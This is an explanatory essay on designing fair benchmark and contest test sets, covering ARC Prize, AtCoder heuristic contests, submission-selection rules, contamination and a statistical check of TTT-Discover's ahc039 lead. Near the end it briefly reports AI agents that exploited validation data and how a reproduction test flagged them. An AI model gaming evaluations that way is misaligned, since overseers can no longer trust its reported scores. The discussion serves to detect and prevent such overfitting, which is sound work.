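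The public set should also exclude people who appear in the training data. If it includes them and the final set does not, models that recognise individuals will score higher on the leaderboard. If all three sets contain different people, the public score at least measures how well a model works on people it was not trained on.

Handmade puzzles can be related too, if the same solution works for several of them. When the ARC Prize organisers assembled puzzles for the second version of their benchmark, reviewers compared them side by side and marked two as redundant if one program would probably solve both (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

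### When a deliberate difference is fair

The newest ARC puzzles are interactive environments, and the organisers deliberately chose private ones that differ from the public ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the public set demonstrates the format but does not cover all the mechanics in the private set, which reduces the risk of targeted optimisation. The new version has more private puzzles than public ones, whereas the previous version had about ten public puzzles for each private one.

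This is fair because the organisers announce it and want to measure the ability to cope with unfamiliar rules. The same decision would be unfair in ahc006, where the problem statement gives the exact procedure for generating delivery orders. A system test on instances generated differently would penalise entrants who relied on that procedure.

Most contests fall between these two. An organiser who wants to test for robustness should say in advance what may change, such as the region or the size of the instances, and make a similar change between the training and public sets so that entrants can practise. Unannounced changes mostly reward lucky guesses. In the polymer contest, the offset that helped the winning team happened to suit the shift in the private labels.

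Different instances are also rarely equally hard, so the gap is difficult to interpret. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the organisers intended all evaluation sets in the first version of ARC to be equally hard but found evidence that the public one was easier. They list small samples, overfitting to the public examples, contaminated models and uncalibrated difficulty as possible reasons. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports drops of 10–20% between public and private scores, but without calibrated sets one can't tell how much of that is overfitting. Only 13 of the 66 papers it covers gave both scores.

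To measure difficulty directly for ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles. They then divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy in the public, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point. If an AI system has not overfitted, ARC Prize expects its scores on the three sets to differ by less than one point too.

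That expectation is for the average difference, and a single system's scores can differ by much more. A score of 50% on 120 independent puzzles has a standard error of 4.6 points. When ARC Prize verifies a submission, it accepts differences of up to three points between public and semi-private scores for the second version. Even if the public score had no random error, a system near 50% that had not overfitted could exceed that limit about half the time, although matching the sets by difficulty should make this less common. The limits are 10 points for the first version and 15 for the third, whose public puzzles are harder than the semi-private ones.

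### Whether public instances should count

After the deadline, an organiser can rank entries on new instances alone or on the public and new instances together. AtCoder uses only new instances in its long contests. DrivenData, a platform for machine-learning competitions, used the public and hidden portions combined to determine the winners of at least one contest, according to a reply on its forum to an entrant called wdong.

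Pooling has a real advantage, since the average covers more instances. Suppose there are $n$ public and $m$ final instances, and tuning has raised an entry's public average by $b$ above its true value. The pooled average is then too high by $bn/(n+m)$, but its random error is smaller. Comparing the expected squared errors shows that pooling helps only if

$$b<s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}.$$

The right-hand side is the standard deviation the gap would have from chance alone. With 100 instances in each set and an $s$ of 10%, it is 1.4%. Choosing the best of ten equally good, independent candidates on 100 instances inflates the score by 1.5%, so pooling makes the result worse after only ten tries.

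When the final set is much larger than the public one, pooling them makes little difference. Adding 50 public instances to 2,000 final ones would reduce the standard error from 0.224% to 0.221%. An entrant who had chosen from 1,000 equally good, independent candidates would gain about 0.11%. Pooling would therefore give a small advantage to the entrant who searched hardest on the public set, while barely improving the precision of the organiser's results.

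Pooling makes sense mainly if labels are very expensive and entrants see few scores or none. The DrivenData contest weakened its hidden portion further by automatically selecting each entrant's best submission. An entrant objected that this rewarded people for resubmitting the same model with different random seeds. The reply was that entrants could submit only three times a day, but that would still allow 180 submissions in 60 days. The best of 180 equally good, independent submissions would appear about 2.7 standard errors too good, even if the selection used only the hidden instances.

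Whichever rule organisers choose, entrants need to know it from the start so they can decide whether to protect against rare failures or chase the displayed score. AtCoder once mistakenly posted the rules for long contests on the page of a short one. It corrected the mistake on the contest's *質問* (questions and answers) page, saying that the wait between submissions was five minutes and that there would be no system test.

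### One hundred puzzles and 10,000 scores

A final set loses some of its value each time an organiser reports a score on it, because entrants in the next contest can learn from the result. Chollet and colleagues report, for example, that four competitions on the first version of ARC between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden puzzles, which were also used to score entries on the live leaderboard. They estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores.

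The simplest attack, a majority vote among random guesses, fails on these puzzles because each answer is a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a random guess is almost never right. But entrants can keep whichever solving techniques raise the score, so over several years and many teams, programs could become suited to the kinds of rule that happen to occur in these 100 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues consider this a substantial risk.

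One hundred puzzles are too few to score 10,000 programs accurately, even if the programs are fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees with 95% confidence only that every score is within 25 percentage points of its true value.

The available results nevertheless show little sign of overfitting. In 2024 the organisers added a separate *semi-private* set of 100 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues list scores on it for two earlier competition entries. The 2020 winner scored 20% on the old hidden set and 17% on the new one. An entry from the team that won in 2024 scored 53.5% on the old set and 56% on the new one. Chance alone would give the difference between scores on two sets of 100 puzzles a standard deviation of five to seven points, so it could easily explain both changes. Two entries can't rule out modest overfitting, and the sets may not have been equally hard, but most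 of the rise from 20% to 53.5% was evidently real progress.

Another weakness of the hidden puzzles was that many could be solved by brute-force search over possible programs. New puzzles of the same kind would have had the same weakness. The best entry in 2020 solved 20% of the puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one team, mostly through this kind of search. An organiser who wants to measure something other than computing power should run a simple brute-force search on the candidate instances and remove those it solves.

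### What ARC Prize changed

For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) replaced the old hidden set, which had been used for both the leaderboard and the prizes, with two sets of new puzzles. The organisers used a semi-private set of 120 puzzles for the live leaderboard and a private set of another 120 to decide the prizes. They reported scores on the private set only once, after the contest had closed. Teams also had to publish their solutions before they learned their final scores, so they could not wait to see their results before deciding whether to share their code.

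Entrants could still overfit to the semi-private set, on which Chollet and colleagues count 15,154 entries. But no private score could influence an entry before the result. This is the main benefit, since a score on 120 puzzles is hardly more precise than a score on 100. For 1,455 teams with one entry each, the scores are still guaranteed to be accurate only to within 21 points.

The organisers did not replace the private set every year. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) page announces a second contest on the same version, with public standings based on the semi-private set and the final result on the private one. It says this will be the last official Kaggle competition to use that version. Entrants in 2026 could start from the published 2025 winning programs, which the organisers had chosen by their scores on private puzzles. Those few programs reveal some information about the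 private puzzles, though far less than 10,000 scores would.

The cost of new puzzles may help explain this choice. The volunteers who tested the second version received $115–150 for each of 515 sessions, plus $5 for every puzzle solved, for a total of roughly $100,000. That does not include the cost of writing and reviewing the puzzles.

Testing commercial AI models creates another way for puzzles to leak, because the organisers must send the semi-private puzzles to other companies' servers. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to retain any data, and publishes a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also monitors the difference between public and semi-private scores. A shrinking difference may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked, since models can then do as well on them as on the public ones, but the difference also shrinks when scores on both sets approach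 100%.

### When old instances become training data

Publishing the final test set after a contest lets entrants check the result and study their mistakes. But AI developers train models on much of the public web, so a later entrant may use a model trained on the answers. Cioppa and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent body hold some test data, which they call *golden samples*, and never release it, even after the evaluation. They concede that collecting and labelling data for this purpose may be too expensive.

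Even a secret set gives less protection if it closely resembles published data. Chollet and colleagues argue that this is now happening with the first two ARC versions. Their instructions to Google's Gemini 3 model represented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers.

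This is good evidence that the model had learned from ARC data. It is weaker evidence that the score was inflated, because a colour code is not enough to solve a puzzle, and the organisers say they cannot measure the effect. Training on the public puzzles is also legitimate. The concern is that a model trained on very many similar puzzles can do well on the private set but be unable to handle anything less familiar.

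In heuristic contests, reusing an old problem is a bigger risk than reusing old seeds. Once a contest is over, its problem statement and winning programs may enter training data, and a model that has learned the winning method will do well on any seed. New seeds for ahc058 would therefore detect overfitting to the original hidden inputs, but not a model's use of solutions from its training data. Imajuku and colleagues found no sign of contamination in their 2025 experiments, but they plan to keep adding new problems to their benchmark.

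AtCoder used to publish its test cases to help users learn, but suspended this because of misuse, such as copying its judging system to other environments, according to its *Suspension of Test Case Publication*. Withholding the files also protects them from use in AI training, though that was not AtCoder's reason.

### Secret seeds, late draws and retirement

Keeping seeds secret works only if entrants can't guess them. If the public instances use seeds 0 to 99, seeds 100 to 2,099 are an obvious guess for the final set. Random 64-bit seeds avoid this problem, as long as the generator uses all 64 bits. Secrecy also depends on everyone with access to the seeds, including staff and contractors.

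If organisers draw the seeds after the deadline, the seeds cannot leak while entrants can still change their programs. To show that they did not pick seeds to favour someone, organisers can announce a public source of randomness in advance, such as the numbers of a particular lottery draw, and derive the seeds from it by a published rule. Anyone can then regenerate the final set and check the scores. The method works only when the organisers hold the entrants' programs and can generate new instances easily.

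Organisers with little labelled data can reuse a test set for longer by scoring only one or two selected entries per team on it and recording every score they disclose. A retired set is still useful as practice material for the next contest, but once it is public, a high score on it no longer shows that an entry can handle new instances.

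## Picking the entry to submit and checking a reported score

Once the final set is ready, the organiser needs a rule for choosing which of an entrant's submissions to run on it. The rule determines whether the entrant or a program makes the choice, and how much luck affects the official score.

### Which submission counts

In its long contests, AtCoder runs the system test only on each entrant's last submission that compiled. An entrant who prefers an earlier program has to submit it again. AHC066 made entrants wait 30 minutes between submissions, so anyone who uploaded the wrong file in the last half hour could not replace it. In *final submission selection*, an organiser on the platform AIcrowd argued for this rule on the grounds that entrants can decide for themselves which submission is their best.

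A Kaggle entrant explained on DrivenData's forum that entrants there can usually mark up to two submissions for the final ranking, and the better one counts. This avoids last-minute accidents and lets a team hedge, for example by selecting one version with a multiplier and one without in a forecasting contest.

Other platforms choose the final entry for the entrant. In Zindi's *How does private leaderboard submission work?* (2024), an entrant understood the rules to mean that the platform automatically takes each team's two best public submissions. A reply in AIcrowd's *Which submission is used for private LB scoring?* warns that an entry chosen this way may be overfitted to the public leaderboard. The entrant also can't withdraw an experimental submission, so if a team tries a multiplier out of curiosity and gets a lucky public score, that submission becomes its final entry.

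DrivenData has used each entrant's submission with the best final score. An entrant called aiva00, in *How to pick which submission is used as the final one*, did not trust the small public sample and asked to choose a more robust submission. This rule makes that unnecessary, because a robust submission that does better on the final set is picked automatically. But the final set is then used both to choose the submission and to score it. An entrant in DrivenData's *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score* pointed out that one could submit the same model with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and the luckiest threshold would count.

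Another entrant on DrivenData's forum described a version for regression, in which the entrant submits predictions $x$, $x+1$, $x+2$, $x-1$ and $x-2$. Suppose the final values are on average 1.8 units higher than an otherwise good model predicts. This bias adds $1.8^2=3.24$ to the mean squared error of $x$ but only 0.04 to that of $x+2$, so the entrant benefits without having learned anything about the bias.

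The table shows how much luck each rule adds on average for an entrant with 100 equally good, independent submissions. The final set contains public instances only in the last row.

| Rule | Luck in the official score, in standard errors | What the rule rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last submission | 0 | Good testing of one's own, and care at the deadline |
| Better of two that the entrant selects | 0.56 | Good testing of one's own, and hedging |
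| Best public score | 0 | Tuning to the public set |
| Best final score | 2.5 | Many varied submissions |
| Best score on a single set used throughout | 2.5 or more | Many submissions, and tuning to that set |

With 2,000 final rows and 85% accuracy, 2.5 standard errors are two percentage points. The zero for the best public score is a little misleading, because the entry behind it may be a poor choice even though its official score is unbiased.

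The last row describes AtCoder's short contests that count the highest score. Entrants in such a contest may be able to get a new score by resubmitting the same program. For example, the program in AtCoder's *提出 #65734651*, a submission to ahc039, takes its random numbers partly from the clock, so it searches differently each time it runs. An entrant who submitted it unchanged every five minutes for four hours would keep the best of about 48 scores.

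By contrast, a contest on the CodaLab platform allowed only three submissions to the test server, counted the last valid one and set the displayed scores to zero, apparently so that entrants could not rely on luck (Radu, 2020).

For most contests, letting the entrant choose one or two entries seems best. The choice then doesn't depend on the final set, and entrants often have better evidence than the public score.

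### Choosing one program from thousands

An AI system may finish its search with thousands of candidates and room for one. The program with the best search score is likely to have been lucky, and testing every candidate thoroughly may take too long. A shortlist gets around both problems:

1. Before the search, set aside instances that it will never use. In a heuristic contest, this only requires reserving some random seeds.
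2. Run the search and score every candidate on the search set.
3. Take the ten candidates with the best scores, but only two or three from any one family of near-copies. Put the first program that worked on the list as well, in case the search has made things worse.
4. Run the shortlist on the reserved instances under the contest's time limit, and compare the programs instance by instance.
5. Submit the program with the best average there, and stop.

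Stopping matters because if an agent resumes its search after seeing the results, the reserved instances become search instances. It then needs new reserved instances for the next choice.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good candidates, with 50 search instances and a spread of 10%, rescoring a shortlist of ten on 2,000 fresh instances reduces the inflation from 4.6% to 0.3%. Rescoring all 1,000 candidates on those fresh instances reduces it only to 0.7%.

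Candidates usually differ in quality, which makes the shortlist more useful. Suppose their true performance has a standard deviation of 1.4%, the same as the error in their search scores. The table compares three ways of choosing by their advantage over the average candidate. For simplicity, the shortlist is the ten candidates with the best search scores.

| How the agent chooses | Program runs | Apparent advantage | True advantage |
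| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on the 50 search instances | 50,000 | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Ten best, rescored on 2,000 fresh instances | 70,000 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| All 1,000, rescored on 2,000 fresh instances | 2,050,000 | 4.6% | 4.5% |

Rescoring the shortlist improves real performance by one percentage point and takes 20,000 extra runs, or about ten minutes at two seconds per run on 64 cores. Rescoring everything would add another 0.3 points but take more than 17 hours, which is impossible in a four-hour contest. The remaining inflation in the score is below 0.1 points because most of the differences within the shortlist are now real. An entrant who wants to publish an unbiased score can run the chosen program once more on a third set of instances.

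These figures depend on the search set being small. In the AIRA2 experiments, choosing by a separate selection set was only marginally better than choosing by the search set. Reserving data is also a bigger disadvantage when nobody can generate more. Hambardzumyan and colleagues withheld 20% of the labelled data from their agent's training, while the rival systems in their comparison could use all of it.

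### Seven checks on a reported score

Someone judging a published result can start with checks that require only the paper or the contest records, then run programs if the claim passes them.

1. **Were the final instances unseen?** If the entrant had the instances, or scores on them, during development, the reported score is a public score.
2. **How many scorer calls did the entrant make?** The useful numbers are how many candidates the search scored, on how many instances, and whether these stayed the same.
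3. **Are the public and final scores side by side?** They need to be averages per instance, under the same scoring rule. A final score alone can still be sound, but it doesn't reveal how much the search overfitted.
4. **How many entries did the entrant try on the final set?** Unreported attempts count too. If the entries are equally good and independent, reporting the best of three adds 0.85 standard errors.
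5. **Does the lead hold on fresh seeds?** Both programs should run on the same new instances and the same machine. The judge then divides the average difference by its standard error.
6. **Does the code contain stored answers?** Large tables and conditions that match particular inputs deserve a close look. The judge can also change a known instance in a way that shouldn't matter, for example by reflecting a map from left to right. A program that looks up its answer will usually fail on the reflected map.
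7. **Can a fresh agent reproduce the result from a short description?** If it can't, the result may depend on details fitted to the public instances.

Some evidence supports the last check. In the compression experiment by Bertran and colleagues, the test flagged all the exploiting checkpoints and 9% of the honest ones (100% sensitivity and 91% specificity). If ten of 200 contest entries exploited their validation data, a test with these error rates would flag those ten and about 17 honest entries. A failed reproduction therefore justifies reading an entry's code, but is weak grounds for disqualifying it. The rates also come from agents that trained directly on validation data, which is cruder than most overfitting.

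### TTT-Discover's 65-point lead on ahc039

TTT-Discover, the method that trains a language model on a single problem, scored 567,062 on ahc039, where the best human entrant had scored 566,997. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that their program would have come first if they had submitted it during the contest.

The researchers seem not to have seen AtCoder's hidden cases during training. They trained on seeds 0 to 149 of the public generator and submitted their programs for scoring on the hidden cases afterwards. The search started from an ALE-Agent program that was less independent of those cases, since its score on them was already known.

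The language models may also have learned from published solutions. Veličković and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on a variant of ahc039 by using a model released before the contest on 10 November 2024. ALE-Agent's program came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model. Such learning would affect how much credit the AI deserves for the ideas, but not which program is better.

The search scored up to 25,600 programs on the same 150 local instances, and picking the best of so many probably inflated its local score. The researchers' main results table gives only AtCoder's scores, and the training reward for ahc039 used a different scale, based on where a score would have placed in the contest. Measuring the gap between local scores and scores on new instances would require running the released program on seeds 0 to 149 and on new seeds, using the contest's scoring rule.

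After training, the researchers submitted their three highest-scoring programs to AtCoder. They could have rescored a shortlist on fresh seeds first. If they reported the best of the three hidden scores, luck may have raised the result. For three equally good, independent programs whose scores on a single map typically differ by nine fish, picking the best total would add about 65 points on average, which is as large as the whole lead.

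The human score may also be partly luck, since the winner could have made about 48 submissions and seen a score on those same 150 cases each time.

#### How small the paired spread would have to be

TTT-Discover's 65-point lead looks very small when divided among the cases. The page for the ALE-Agent submission lists 150 hidden cases worth up to 5,000 points each. A program's score on each case is the number of mackerel in its net minus the number of sardines, plus one. TTT-Discover averaged about 3,780 points per case and led by $65/150=0.43$ points per case, less than half of what one mackerel adds to the score.

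Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across cases, of the difference between the two programs' scores. For a total lead $L$ over $m$ cases to be at least two standard errors,

$$\frac Lm\ge\frac{2s}{\sqrt m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\le\frac{L}{2\sqrt m}=\frac{65}{2\sqrt{150}}\approx2.7.$$

The score difference between the two programs would have to vary by no more than 2.7 fish from map to map, or 0.07% of the average score. That would be surprising for two programs with separate origins, each solving a hard geometry problem in two seconds. If it varied by 1% of the average score, or 38 fish, the standard error of the total difference would be about 460 points, seven times the lead.

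The same calculation supports TTT-Discover's other leads much better.

| Compared with | Lead in points | Lead per case | Largest spread for two standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 65 | 0.43 | 2.7 (0.07%) |
| ShinkaEvolve | 9,036 | 60 | 369 (9.8%) |
| Second-best human | 9,850 | 66 | 402 (10.6%) |
| ALE-Agent | 16,415 | 109 | 670 (17.7%) |

A spread of less than 10% between strong programs is plausible, so the improvement over ALE-Agent's program and the leads over ShinkaEvolve and the second-best human are very probably real. These leads are too large to dismiss, even with some luck from choosing among three programs.

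Small differences in computing conditions could also affect a lead of 0.01%. The researchers submitted in C++23 with the GCC 15.2.0 compiler, while AtCoder's page for the earlier ALE-Agent submission lists version 12.2. An older compiler, like the slower machines in some of AtCoder's system tests, may leave a program time for slightly fewer search steps.

#### Winning on 150 cases and being the better program

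TTT-Discover's program scored 65 points higher than the human winner's on AtCoder's 150 cases. A lead that small is almost no evidence about which program is better across all maps from this generator.

Running both programs on fresh seeds could show whether the lead is real. If the paired spread is 1%, confirming a true lead of this size at two standard errors would take about 30,000 maps, or about half an hour on 64 cores. With a spread of 3%, it would take 270,000 maps and just under five hours. The researchers have released their program, and AtCoder lets people view entrants' submissions after a contest. Running both on one machine would also remove any advantage from the newer compiler.

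Reproducing the program from a short description can't distinguish between them. The paper's one-sentence summary of the program is to build a pool of promising rectangles, join some into a net, then improve it by simulated annealing. A fresh agent might get close to the same score from this summary, which would suggest that the method is sound. But Bertran and colleagues counted a reproduction as successful if it was within 5%. In this contest, 5% is about 28,000 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place.

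Even a confirmed lead on ahc039 would only show that an entry beat a program written in four hours. Imajuku and colleagues report that AHC participants often beat the best contest score afterwards, when they can keep improving their programs without a deadline. Anyone claiming to have surpassed the best human program for ahc039 would need to compare against those later programs too.
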